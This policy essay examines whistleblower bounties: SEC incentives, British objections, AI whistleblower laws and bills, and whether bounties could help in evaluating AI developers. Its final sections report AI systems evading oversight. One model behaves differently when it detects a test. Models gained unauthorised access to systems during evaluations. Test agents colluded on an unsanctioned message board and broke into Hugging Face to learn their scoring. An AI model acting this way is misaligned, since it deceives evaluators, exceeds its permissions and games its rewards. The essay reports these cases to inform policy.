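Because an award is a percentage of the money collected, letting a fraud grow before reporting it can lead to a bigger award. The incentive to wait is strongest just below the SEC's $1 million threshold. If the clerk's evidence would support $900,000 in sanctions, she would get no award by reporting today, but she could get up to $330,000 by waiting until it would support $1.1 million.

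Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg (2017) tested this situation in an experiment that Nyreröd describes. Participants read about an employee who had discovered an $800,000 fraud against the government and judged whether the employee would report it immediately or wait. Some were told that rewards were available for frauds of at least $700,000, and others that the minimum was $900,000. Participants thought the employee was more likely to delay under the $900,000 minimum, which the fraud had not yet reached. They were predicting someone else's behavior in an invented case, so the result is better evidence that people understand the incentive than of how often they act on it.

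Above the threshold, waiting is a worse gamble. Suppose the clerk could report now and receive 30% of $4 million, or $1.2 million. If she waits a year and the SEC cuts her share to 15% because of the delay, it would have to collect $8 million for her to receive the same amount. Meanwhile, a colleague could report first, or the company could run out of money.

In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had delayed reporting, which suggests that delay is common enough to matter. The SEC does not say why these people waited, and fear of losing a job would explain the delay as well as greed would.

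### Entrapment, collusion and hush money

In 2014, Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), suggested that a trader might draw others into an insider-dealing scheme in order to report them for a reward. The SEC reduces this temptation by limiting awards to people who planned or started a violation, but someone with a smaller role can still get paid. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced four awards because of the recipients' culpability.

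A company and a whistleblower could profit by colluding if the reward is larger than the sanction. Suppose a violation carries a $1 million sanction and a $1.5 million reward. The company could break the law, have an employee report it, pay the sanction and split the remaining $500,000 with the employee. Beri and Baker therefore recommend that the reward always stay below the sanction. SEC rewards meet this condition because they are capped at 30% of the sanctions collected.

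The condition assumes that the people who share the reward also pay the sanction. At a public company, the shareholders usually pay most of it. A manager could in theory commit a fraud, let a friend report it and take part of a $3 million award while the shareholders paid $10 million. The manager's own risk of penalties, dismissal and prison deters this.

Keeping the reward below the sanction also leaves room for hush money. If a report would certainly cost the company $10 million and earn the employee $3 million, both would be better off with a secret payment of $5 million. The SEC's rule against impeding reports forbids such a deal, but neither side would want to reveal it. The best protection is probably for several people to know about the fraud. If four employees could each earn $3 million by reporting it, paying all four to stay silent would cost more than the sanction.

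### The British case against rewards

Two British regulators, the FCA and PRA, advised against rewards in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014). They feared malicious tips and damage to internal reporting. They also thought it would look bad to pay millions to well-paid bankers for doing their duty. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission had asked for research into how American rewards worked, so the regulators visited US agencies in autumn 2013, and the FCA lent a member of staff to the SEC.

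Their central factual claim was that there was "as yet no empirical evidence" that incentives increased the number or quality of disclosures to regulators. They added that none of the US agencies they visited had seen a significant increase in either.

The SEC's figures at the time partly supported them. Its tips rose by only 8% between fiscal 2012 and 2013, while the number of whistleblowing cases recorded by the FCA, which offered no rewards, rose by 42% from 2012 to 2013. But two years was too short a trial for a program that takes several years to pay anyone, and the SEC's tips later increased many times over.

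The regulators also overlooked existing research. Buccirossi and colleagues point to Dyck, Morse and Zingales's 2010 comparison of healthcare with other industries. That study doesn't contradict the regulators' claim if the claim is read narrowly, because it counted frauds that employees exposed, not reports to a regulator. But a reader in Parliament would have wrongly concluded that there was no evidence that rewards worked.

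Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, responded that much of the writing on rewards, including some by important institutions, had no empirical support or contradicted independent research. They were not neutral either. Nyreröd recalls that Spagnolo was "furious" about the British note and had him start working on the subject so that they could reply.

The regulators' other claims were a mixture:

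- **Rewards benefit very few people.** This is true, as the SEC's figures still show. It does not settle whether rewards work, because an employee can come forward in the hope of an award and never receive one.
- **The American route gives whistleblowers no extra protection.** This is misleading, because Dodd-Frank's right to sue over retaliation does not depend on winning an award.
- **The programs are complex and costly to run.** Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2019), in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, estimated the staff cost at $2,263 per SEC tip, against about $60,000 in sanctions. They assumed that all 30 staff earned the agency's highest salary, which makes the estimate too high. But they counted only the whistleblower office, leaving out the people who sort tips and investigate them, which makes it too low.
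- **Courts may distrust a witness who stands to gain.** This is a serious problem in some cases. Officials in the Justice Department's Civil Division told congressional auditors in 2011 that they generally avoided relying on whistleblowers to prove a case for this reason. Nyreröd replies that good tips lead investigators to emails and records that can be checked without trusting the person who sent them.

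In 2018, the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, sent the Bank of England a rebuttal of the 2014 claims. Woods (2018), the head of the PRA, replied that opinions on rewards reflected local legal and social norms, and that the PRA wanted employees to feel able to speak up without fear. He therefore considered the size of fines the wrong measure of success. He did not defend the 2014 claims in detail. Instead of offering rewards, the PRA had made banks set up internal channels and put a senior director in charge of protecting people who used them.

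This position is easier to defend than the 2014 one, because a regulator can reasonably prefer prevention to punishment. But it doesn't resolve what an employee should do if the senior director is part of the problem.

### Britain changes its mind

Britain rewarded informers from the 8th century until 1951, according to Nyreröd, so the practice is not foreign to the country. The rewards became hated partly because people made a living by reporting petty offenses, which is a good argument for paying rewards only in large cases, as the SEC does.

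Britain also kept some payments to informants. The Competition and Markets Authority pays for information about cartels, which are secret agreements between companies to fix prices or share out markets. In 2019 its chairman, Andrew Tyrie, complained that the £100,000 limit on these payments would probably not even compensate a typical whistleblower for losing their job. The authority raised the limit to £250,000 in 2023.

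Nick Ephgrave then supported larger rewards as director of the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery. He said that *The Inside Track* (2024), a study of rewards for reporting economic crime, made "an unanswerable case". The law firm Freshfields also noticed "some noises of support" from the FCA. *Adopting a system of financial rewards for whistleblowers in the UK*, by the law firm TLT, went further and said that the FCA had dropped its opposition.

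The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, went furthest. In November 2025 it opened a scheme that pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the extra tax it collects because of their tip, if that tax is at least £1.5 million. The terms closely resemble those of the American tax program. The scheme does not cover accounting fraud that costs investors money without reducing a company's tax bill, so whistleblowers in Britain would still earn nothing for most of the cases the SEC program was built for.

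### Sorting tips

Every open program receives reports that lead nowhere, and a regulator has to read them to identify them. In fiscal 2025, the SEC's two heaviest filers together sent about 12,000 tips. At ten minutes per tip, reviewing them would take 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job for a year.

That is a small burden for an agency with thousands of employees. Missing a good tip among the bad ones could do far more harm. The SEC failed to act on Markopolos's warnings about Madoff when it had far fewer tips to read, and a bounty that doubles the number of tips without adding staff makes the same mistake more likely. Givati argues that rewards are cheaper than investigators, but an agency that offers rewards still needs people to investigate the tips.

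A minimum sanction helps by giving people less reason to send in small complaints. Software that groups duplicates could also help, particularly with people who send thousands of similar tips. But it still takes someone who understands accounts well to see that a list of 20 invoice numbers is worth a phone call.

### Distrust at work

A bounty also changes how managers see their staff, and a model by Zheng and Nan predicts that very large rewards will make managers secretive. According to the McCombs School of Business, Zheng gives the example of Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, kept information about its faulty devices from employees. Theranos shows how secrecy can make a defect more dangerous, but Holmes had plenty of reasons to be secretive without any bounty.

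Bounties could also make employers reluctant to hire people who might report them. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) describes a model in which an employer turns down a productive worker for fear of being reported. An honest company has less to fear, but it might still avoid an applicant with a history of making complaints if it thinks a false report could succeed.

These are theoretical results, and nobody seems to have measured how much trust a bounty destroys. The closest evidence in Nyreröd's thesis suggests the opposite effect. Jonas Heese and colleagues studied 554 instances of public companies facing qui tam suits between 2002 and 2012. When the Justice Department joined the suit, the company was about 13 percentage points more likely to improve its employee relations afterward and 46% less likely to face another whistleblower's allegations.

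The department joins the stronger cases, so some of these companies may have improved because they had the most to fix. Whistleblowers had already accused the companies in the study, so it also cannot show what happens at an honest company when a manager leaves a junior accountant out of a meeting because the accountant might seek a bounty.

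## Would current law pay an AI developer's employee for a safety report?

Current law usually would not pay an AI developer's employee for a safety report. The SEC can pay the employee only for exposing a securities violation, and the employee can collect a reward under the False Claims Act only if the developer cheated the government. Recent AI laws protect some employees who report dangers but do not pay them. The AI-related bounty proposal that has gone furthest in Congress would reward reports of illegal chip exports, not unsafe models.

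*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives a hypothetical case that shows the gaps in current law. In a routine internal test, a company finds that its new model's safeguards can be bypassed with a little effort, and that the model can then plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and it misrepresents the test results in public. One of the employees who ran the test wants to report this.

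### When an unsafe model becomes a securities case

The SEC could act only on the company's misrepresentation. Securities law forbids misleading people about important facts in connection with buying or selling a security, but it does not forbid releasing a dangerous product. Silence about important facts usually isn't a violation either. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission breaks the main rule against misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

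| What the developer does | Could the SEC bring a case? |
|---|---|
| Releases the model and says nothing about the test | Probably not |
| Tells customers that the model passed, but investors neither see nor rely on the claim | Probably not |
| Tells investors in a private funding round that the model passed | Yes, if the result would matter to a reasonable investor |
| Warns shareholders that the model "could" be misused, when it knows that criminals are already misusing it | Yes, if the misuse would matter to a reasonable investor |

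In the third row, the tester could receive between $2 million and $6 million if the SEC collected $20 million. In the first row, the tester would receive nothing, even if the model were far more dangerous.

The third row applies to private companies because their shares are securities too. In April 2025, the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a private shopping-app company called Nate, with defrauding investors. It alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that Nate's AI completed purchases automatically, when contractors were doing the work by hand. An employee who knew about this could have sought an award for reporting it to the SEC if the sanctions exceeded $1 million.

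Proving that a safety claim is false would probably be harder than proving whether Nate's software completed purchases. A promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague to be false, though a statement that the model refused 99% of requests for attack code is easier to check. The SEC would also have to show that the test result mattered to investors. Most of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on other people, so investors might care only if they expected lawsuits, lost customers or a ban on the model.

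Such a case is easier to bring if the developer is listed on a stock market. A listed company has to publish regular reports that describe the main risks to its business, and investors trade its shares every day, so there are more statements that could mislead someone. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled shareholders by describing misuse of its users' data as a hypothetical risk for more than two years after learning that it had happened. The charges concerned what Facebook told shareholders, even though the harm was to users' privacy. A whistleblower whose report led to a penalty of that size would be due at least $10 million.

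Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft develop AI models and are publicly traded. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), employees at many other leading developers cannot freely sell their shares and often depend on sales the company organizes.

Whether a company is publicly listed also affects its employees' protection against retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of public companies and, since 2010, their subsidiaries. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), Congress added subsidiaries after the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. A tester at an independent private developer would usually have to rely on the Dodd-Frank Act, so they would need to write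 to the SEC before the company retaliated.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold explain that the agreements would have stopped former employees from criticizing OpenAI indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts.

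Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's terms and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Sayidali and colleagues credit the publicity, because the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advises employees at AI companies and campaigns for stronger laws, but Bullock and Arnold give much the same account.

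The following month, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

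- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let employees discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

These employees did not ask for a bounty. They were most concerned about being free to speak and not being punished for it, though money might still have made a difference to their colleagues.

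In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, did not exempt reports to the SEC from the nondisparagement terms, and made employees waive their right to whistleblower awards.

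OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its exit process. Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime sponsor of whistleblower laws, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the allegedly illegal agreements, according to Grassley's office.

The complaint had a good legal basis if the allegations were true. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars companies from impeding reports to the agency. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 under this rule because its separation agreements made employees waive whistleblower awards. No public SEC case against OpenAI seems to have followed the complaint. The SEC usually keeps investigations secret, so this doesn't show that it rejected the complaint.

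Even if a case against OpenAI had succeeded, the people who complained might not have received an award. Monolith's fine was well under the $1 million threshold for awards, so a similar fine against OpenAI would not have led to one.

### False claims to the government

An AI developer that sells to the government can also face a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Act applies to both private and listed companies and has no $1 million minimum. A company found liable can owe three times the government's losses.

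Suppose a federal agency paid $10 million for the model in Bullock and Arnold's example, under a contract that required the developer to report its cybersecurity test results accurately. If the developer knowingly lied about the results and a court decided that the agency had lost all $10 million, the damages would be $30 million, plus penalties. The tester would receive the usual 15% to 30%, or $4.5 million to $9 million.

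Cases over computer security show how this can work. In May 2025, the defense company Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought Raytheon's cybersecurity business, agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not met the security requirements in its defense contracts. The former director of engineering who brought the suit received about $1.5 million.

The suit depends on what the government's contract requires. If the contract has no terms on testing or safeguards, it is much harder to argue that the developer lied to get paid. The false statement must also be important enough to affect the government's decision to pay, so an agency that kept paying after it learned of the weak safeguards would undermine the case. So when an agency writes specific safety requirements into its contracts, it also creates a possible bounty for the developer's staff.

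Gitau and colleagues also point to a law that protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" and of violations of law connected with a contract. Some employees of AI developers may therefore already have federal protection if they report a safety risk, although it is unclear how closely the danger would have to relate to the contract. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to widen a similar law for defense contractors (Congressional Record, 2026).

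### State and European laws

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report violations of the law or a danger from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee every month on any investigation, a right the SEC's rules don't give whistleblowers.

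Attacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage would not meet the $1 billion threshold, so the tester would have to argue that crippling critical infrastructure could kill or injure more than 50 people.

New York would protect the tester more clearly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves whistleblower protection mainly to the state's general labor law. The labor law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception, since most states protect only reports of legal violations.

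In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. People who work with the developers of general-purpose models can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office. The EU's general whistleblower law was due, from August 2026, to protect people who report breaches of the Act. The EU can fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but a whistleblower gets no share of the fine.

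### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced a bill specifically for AI whistleblowers, numbered S.1792. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
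- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. Reports to the press would not be protected. An employee who suffered retaliation could get reinstatement, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The bill offers no award for the report itself.

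The tester's case shows a weakness in the second category. The company did respond to the danger, though badly, and it could argue that its safeguards were appropriate. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond, because an employee would otherwise have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The law that protects federal employees requires proof only of the danger. The objection from Gitau and colleagues seems right, since an AI safety employee would often want to report a weak response.

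The remedies also fit the AI industry poorly. Suppose the company fires the tester, who earns $300,000 a year and takes a year to find another job. Twice the lost pay is $600,000, but the tester could also lose equity worth $2 million. The bill might cover that loss as "compensatory damages", but Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court could treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value. They want the bill to state that taking back equity is retaliation.

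Retaliation can also be hard to prove. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the employer shows otherwise.

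They and Sayidali's group identify several other gaps:

- **Nondisclosure agreements.** The bill would stop companies from using contracts to take away its protections but, unlike Rule 21F-17, would not punish them for writing such contracts.
- **Outside testers.** Someone who works for an independent testing organization might have no protection against the developer whose model they are testing.
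- **State law.** The bill does not cover a report that a developer has violated only SB 53 or the RAISE Act.
- **Visas.** An employer can threaten a foreign employee's immigration status, which the bill does not mention.

Bullock and Arnold view the bill more favorably because its only new duty on companies is not to retaliate, and because it limits reports to officials and people inside the company, which protects trade secrets. That limit also leaves an employee with no one else to report to if both the company and the officials ignore the report.

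### Where the federal bills stand

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Congress almost always passes that bill, so this was probably the protections' best chance of becoming law. But the Senate failed to bring its version to the floor, where senators could have voted on amendments. The Senate vote was 50 to 46, and the House passed its own version 216 to 212, according to POGO, a group that monitors the federal government.

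The two chambers could still add the whistleblower protections while negotiating a final text, which doesn't require a Senate floor vote on amendments. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) said in mid-November that the negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan proposed a much broader law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft, which they published to gather comments before introducing a bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the draft has its own whistleblower protections, though they consider S.1792 stronger. They don't mention a bounty in the draft.

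The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If it overrode the whistleblower parts of SB 53, employees in California would depend on the federal protections that replaced them.

In July, Obernolte and colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report safety incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

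| Law or bill | What a person may report | Who has protection | Status | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and violations of the law | Employees who assess or manage serious safety risks | In force | None |
| New York's labor law | Violations of law and dangers to public health or safety | Employees, former employees and some contractors | In force | None |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower law | Breaches of the AI Act | People who report through their work | Reporting tool open since November 2025 | None |
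| S.1792 and the defense bill amendment | Federal violations, substantial dangers and security weaknesses | Employees and contractors, current and former | Not law by mid-November 2026 | None |

### How much is protection worth?

For a well-paid AI employee, reliable protection could be worth more than a bounty. Suppose the tester has $2 million in equity and a 40% chance of losing it by reporting, which is an expected loss of $800,000. A law that fully protected the equity would eliminate that loss. A bounty with a 1 in 5 chance of being paid would have to be $4 million to offset it, and more if the tester had to wait years for the money.

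But protection only helps restore what an employee had before. It does not make up for other developers' reluctance to hire someone who reported a competitor, and there are few developers to choose from. It also does not cover a fall in the value of the employee's shares. If news of the danger halved the company's value, the tester would lose $1 million even if nobody retaliated. A bounty could compensate for such losses, and it could also give a reason to report to people who risk little by reporting but would otherwise gain nothing.

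### A bounty for reporting smuggled AI chips

The Senate has approved a bounty for reporting one AI-related violation, chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the controls by using front companies and lying about who will use the chips. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that had each handled transactions of more than $100 million.

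Regulators can easily miss these sales. Lawfare describes a case in which the research firm TechInsights found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC appeared to have made a chip sold by Huawei, a Chinese company under US restrictions. TSMC then reported the violation, but millions of chips had already gone to China. Someone who handled the orders or shipments could have reported the sales much earlier.

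The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that the Commerce Department collects because of their information. The fines would also finance the program, so Congress would not need to provide new money. Warner's office describes the bill as modeled on the SEC program. Unlike the SEC, though, the department would have to start a formal investigation within 60 days if it found a report credible, and update the whistleblower every 30 days.

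Other details of the original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), are less generous. The department "may pay" an award, so payment is optional, as it was under the SEC's failed 1988 bounty. Any money left in the fund at the end of the year goes to the Treasury, so the fund might have little in reserve for awards that take several years to decide. The Senate amended the text before passing it, and the House's version includes a $1 million minimum fine, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

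The bill has wide support in Congress. A House committee approved the House version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows that the Senate passed its version unanimously on May 20 and that the House received it the next day. The Senate version was still pending in the House in June.

Whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, explains why a new program is needed. The Treasury Department already offers a bounty for reporting financial sanctions violations, but it does not clearly cover violations of the current export-control law.

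The bounty would mostly benefit people who sell, ship or track chips. The tester in Bullock and Arnold's example could not claim it, because the company did not export anything illegally. Export controls already have clear prohibitions, an agency to enforce them and fines that can fund awards. Federal law has no comparable rules for releasing a dangerous AI model, so there would currently be no fine to fund an award.

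## Could bounties supplement formal evaluation of AI developers?

Bounties could supplement formal evaluation, mainly by exposing developers that mislead evaluators or regulators. Evaluations measure how a model behaves under set conditions, while employees may know that the company skipped a test, hid a bad result or ignored a warning. But the fines in American AI laws are too small to fund an award that would matter to a well-paid AI employee, and developers can create many dangers worth reporting without breaking any rule.

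### What evaluators and employees can see

Suppose a developer runs 25 safety tests on a new model, and the model does badly on five of them. The developer gives outside evaluators only the 20 good results. The evaluators repeat those 20 tests, get the same results and find nothing wrong. The tester who ran the other five knows that the evaluators haven't seen all the results.

| Problem | Can evaluators see it? | Can employees see it? |
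|---|---|---|
| The model can do something dangerous | Yes, if they test for it | Yes, if they have seen it happen |
| The model behaves better when it detects a test | Partly | Partly, from its behavior in daily use |
| The developer skipped a test or hid the results | Only with access to its records | Yes |
| Executives ignored a warning | Rarely | Yes |
| The developer did not report an incident | Rarely | Yes |
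| There is a danger that nobody has noticed or thought to test for | No | No |

Evaluators depend on the developer for access to information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The reviewers worked only from the report itself, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators. But reviewers who see only a developer's report can't check whether it leaves something out, even if they can check its reasoning.

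Evaluators also have to deal with models that recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the British government. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

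This could make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it treats 960 of 1,000 trials as tests, evaluators will see it misbehave about twice, a rate of 0.2%.

A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently, though. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its own audits, found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

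Employees who use a model every day may notice that it behaves worse at work than in tests. They won't notice everything, because several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI.

A bounty cannot help if nobody knows about the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

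Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Apparently nobody knew about it during those seven months, so no reward could have persuaded an employee to report it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### What could OpenAI's staff have reported?

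In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

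METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

The investigation came after the damage, but OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem earlier. The first row of the table comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The other two come from OpenAI's technical report, as described in Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

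| Time | What staff knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the break-in | Two employees told executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time |
| About late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The evaluations continued |
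| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |

The two employees could have taken their concern about monitoring to an outside authority. The team that saw agents on the internet and anyone who disagreed with the June 27 decision had something more specific to report. OpenAI conceded in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

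It is much less clear that any of these people could have earned a bounty, even if California had offered one for violations of SB 53. They would have needed evidence that OpenAI had broken the law, for instance by failing to follow its published safety plan. Poor monitoring of a test is not obviously a violation, and few people in May would have predicted a catastrophe large enough to meet the law's definition.

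The two employees had already warned executives without being offered a reward, so a lack of money was not the problem here either. As in the Madoff case, the people who received the warning did not act on it. An outside official with the power to pause the tests might have helped more than a bounty. But a bounty could have given the executives a stronger reason to listen, because they would have known that the two employees could earn a reward by taking the same emails to a regulator.

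A bounty program would also have to work much faster than the SEC's. The bill on chip smuggling would give the Commerce Department 60 days to open an investigation after a credible tip. If someone had reported the June 27 alert the same day, a 60-day deadline would have fallen on August 26, when OpenAI published its report on the break-in.

Employees can also know about weaknesses that no test of a model would reveal. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had been warning top executives and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some concluded that management cared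 more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

### How far does the comparison with accounting fraud hold?

An AI developer that hides failed tests from a regulator resembles a company that publishes false accounts. In both cases, some employees know that an official document is wrong. A regulator can check their claims against the company's own records without having to decide how dangerous the model is.

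Most other safety concerns are less like the clerk's 20 fake invoices, which broke a clear law, cheated investors and produced profits that the SEC could take back. A developer that narrowly avoids an accident may have broken no rule, harmed nobody and made no illegal profit, leaving no money to share with a whistleblower.

Risk is also harder to judge than fraud. An invoice is either fake or real, but two competent engineers could have disagreed on June 27 about whether to stop the evaluation. A regulator could reward only the warnings that come true, but then it would pay after the harm had happened. If it rewards every plausible-sounding warning instead, it will pay some people for being unusually pessimistic.

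Employees of AI developers also have an unusually large financial stake in their employers' success. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. These employees have more to lose than the clerk if a report lowers the company's value.

Evidence about an AI model can be dangerous if it leaks. Invoices that prove fraud are of little use to a stranger, but a tester who wants to prove that a model helps with cyberattacks may have a record of the model explaining how to carry one out. If the tester sends that record by ordinary email, or the regulator stores it badly, someone could obtain it and use it in an attack.

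Anonymity is weaker too, because few people know any one fact. If five people saw a failed test and only one objected to the release, the company could guess who told the regulator without an investigation. Accounting whistleblowers can face this problem, but it is probably worse at AI developers, which often limit access to unreleased models. Beri and Baker also describe the AI industry as tight-knit, which could worsen the social consequences of reporting.

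A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a safety disclosure from a breach of confidentiality. In autumn 2026 the company fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR.

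OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the firings to METR. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email, which she says the company had let her do for recruiting. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three believe the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, which it denies. The public evidence does not show who is right. A bounty law would need to specify what an employee may disclose, and to whom, so that fewer cases depend on disputes like this one.

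### What can earlier whistleblowers teach an AI program?

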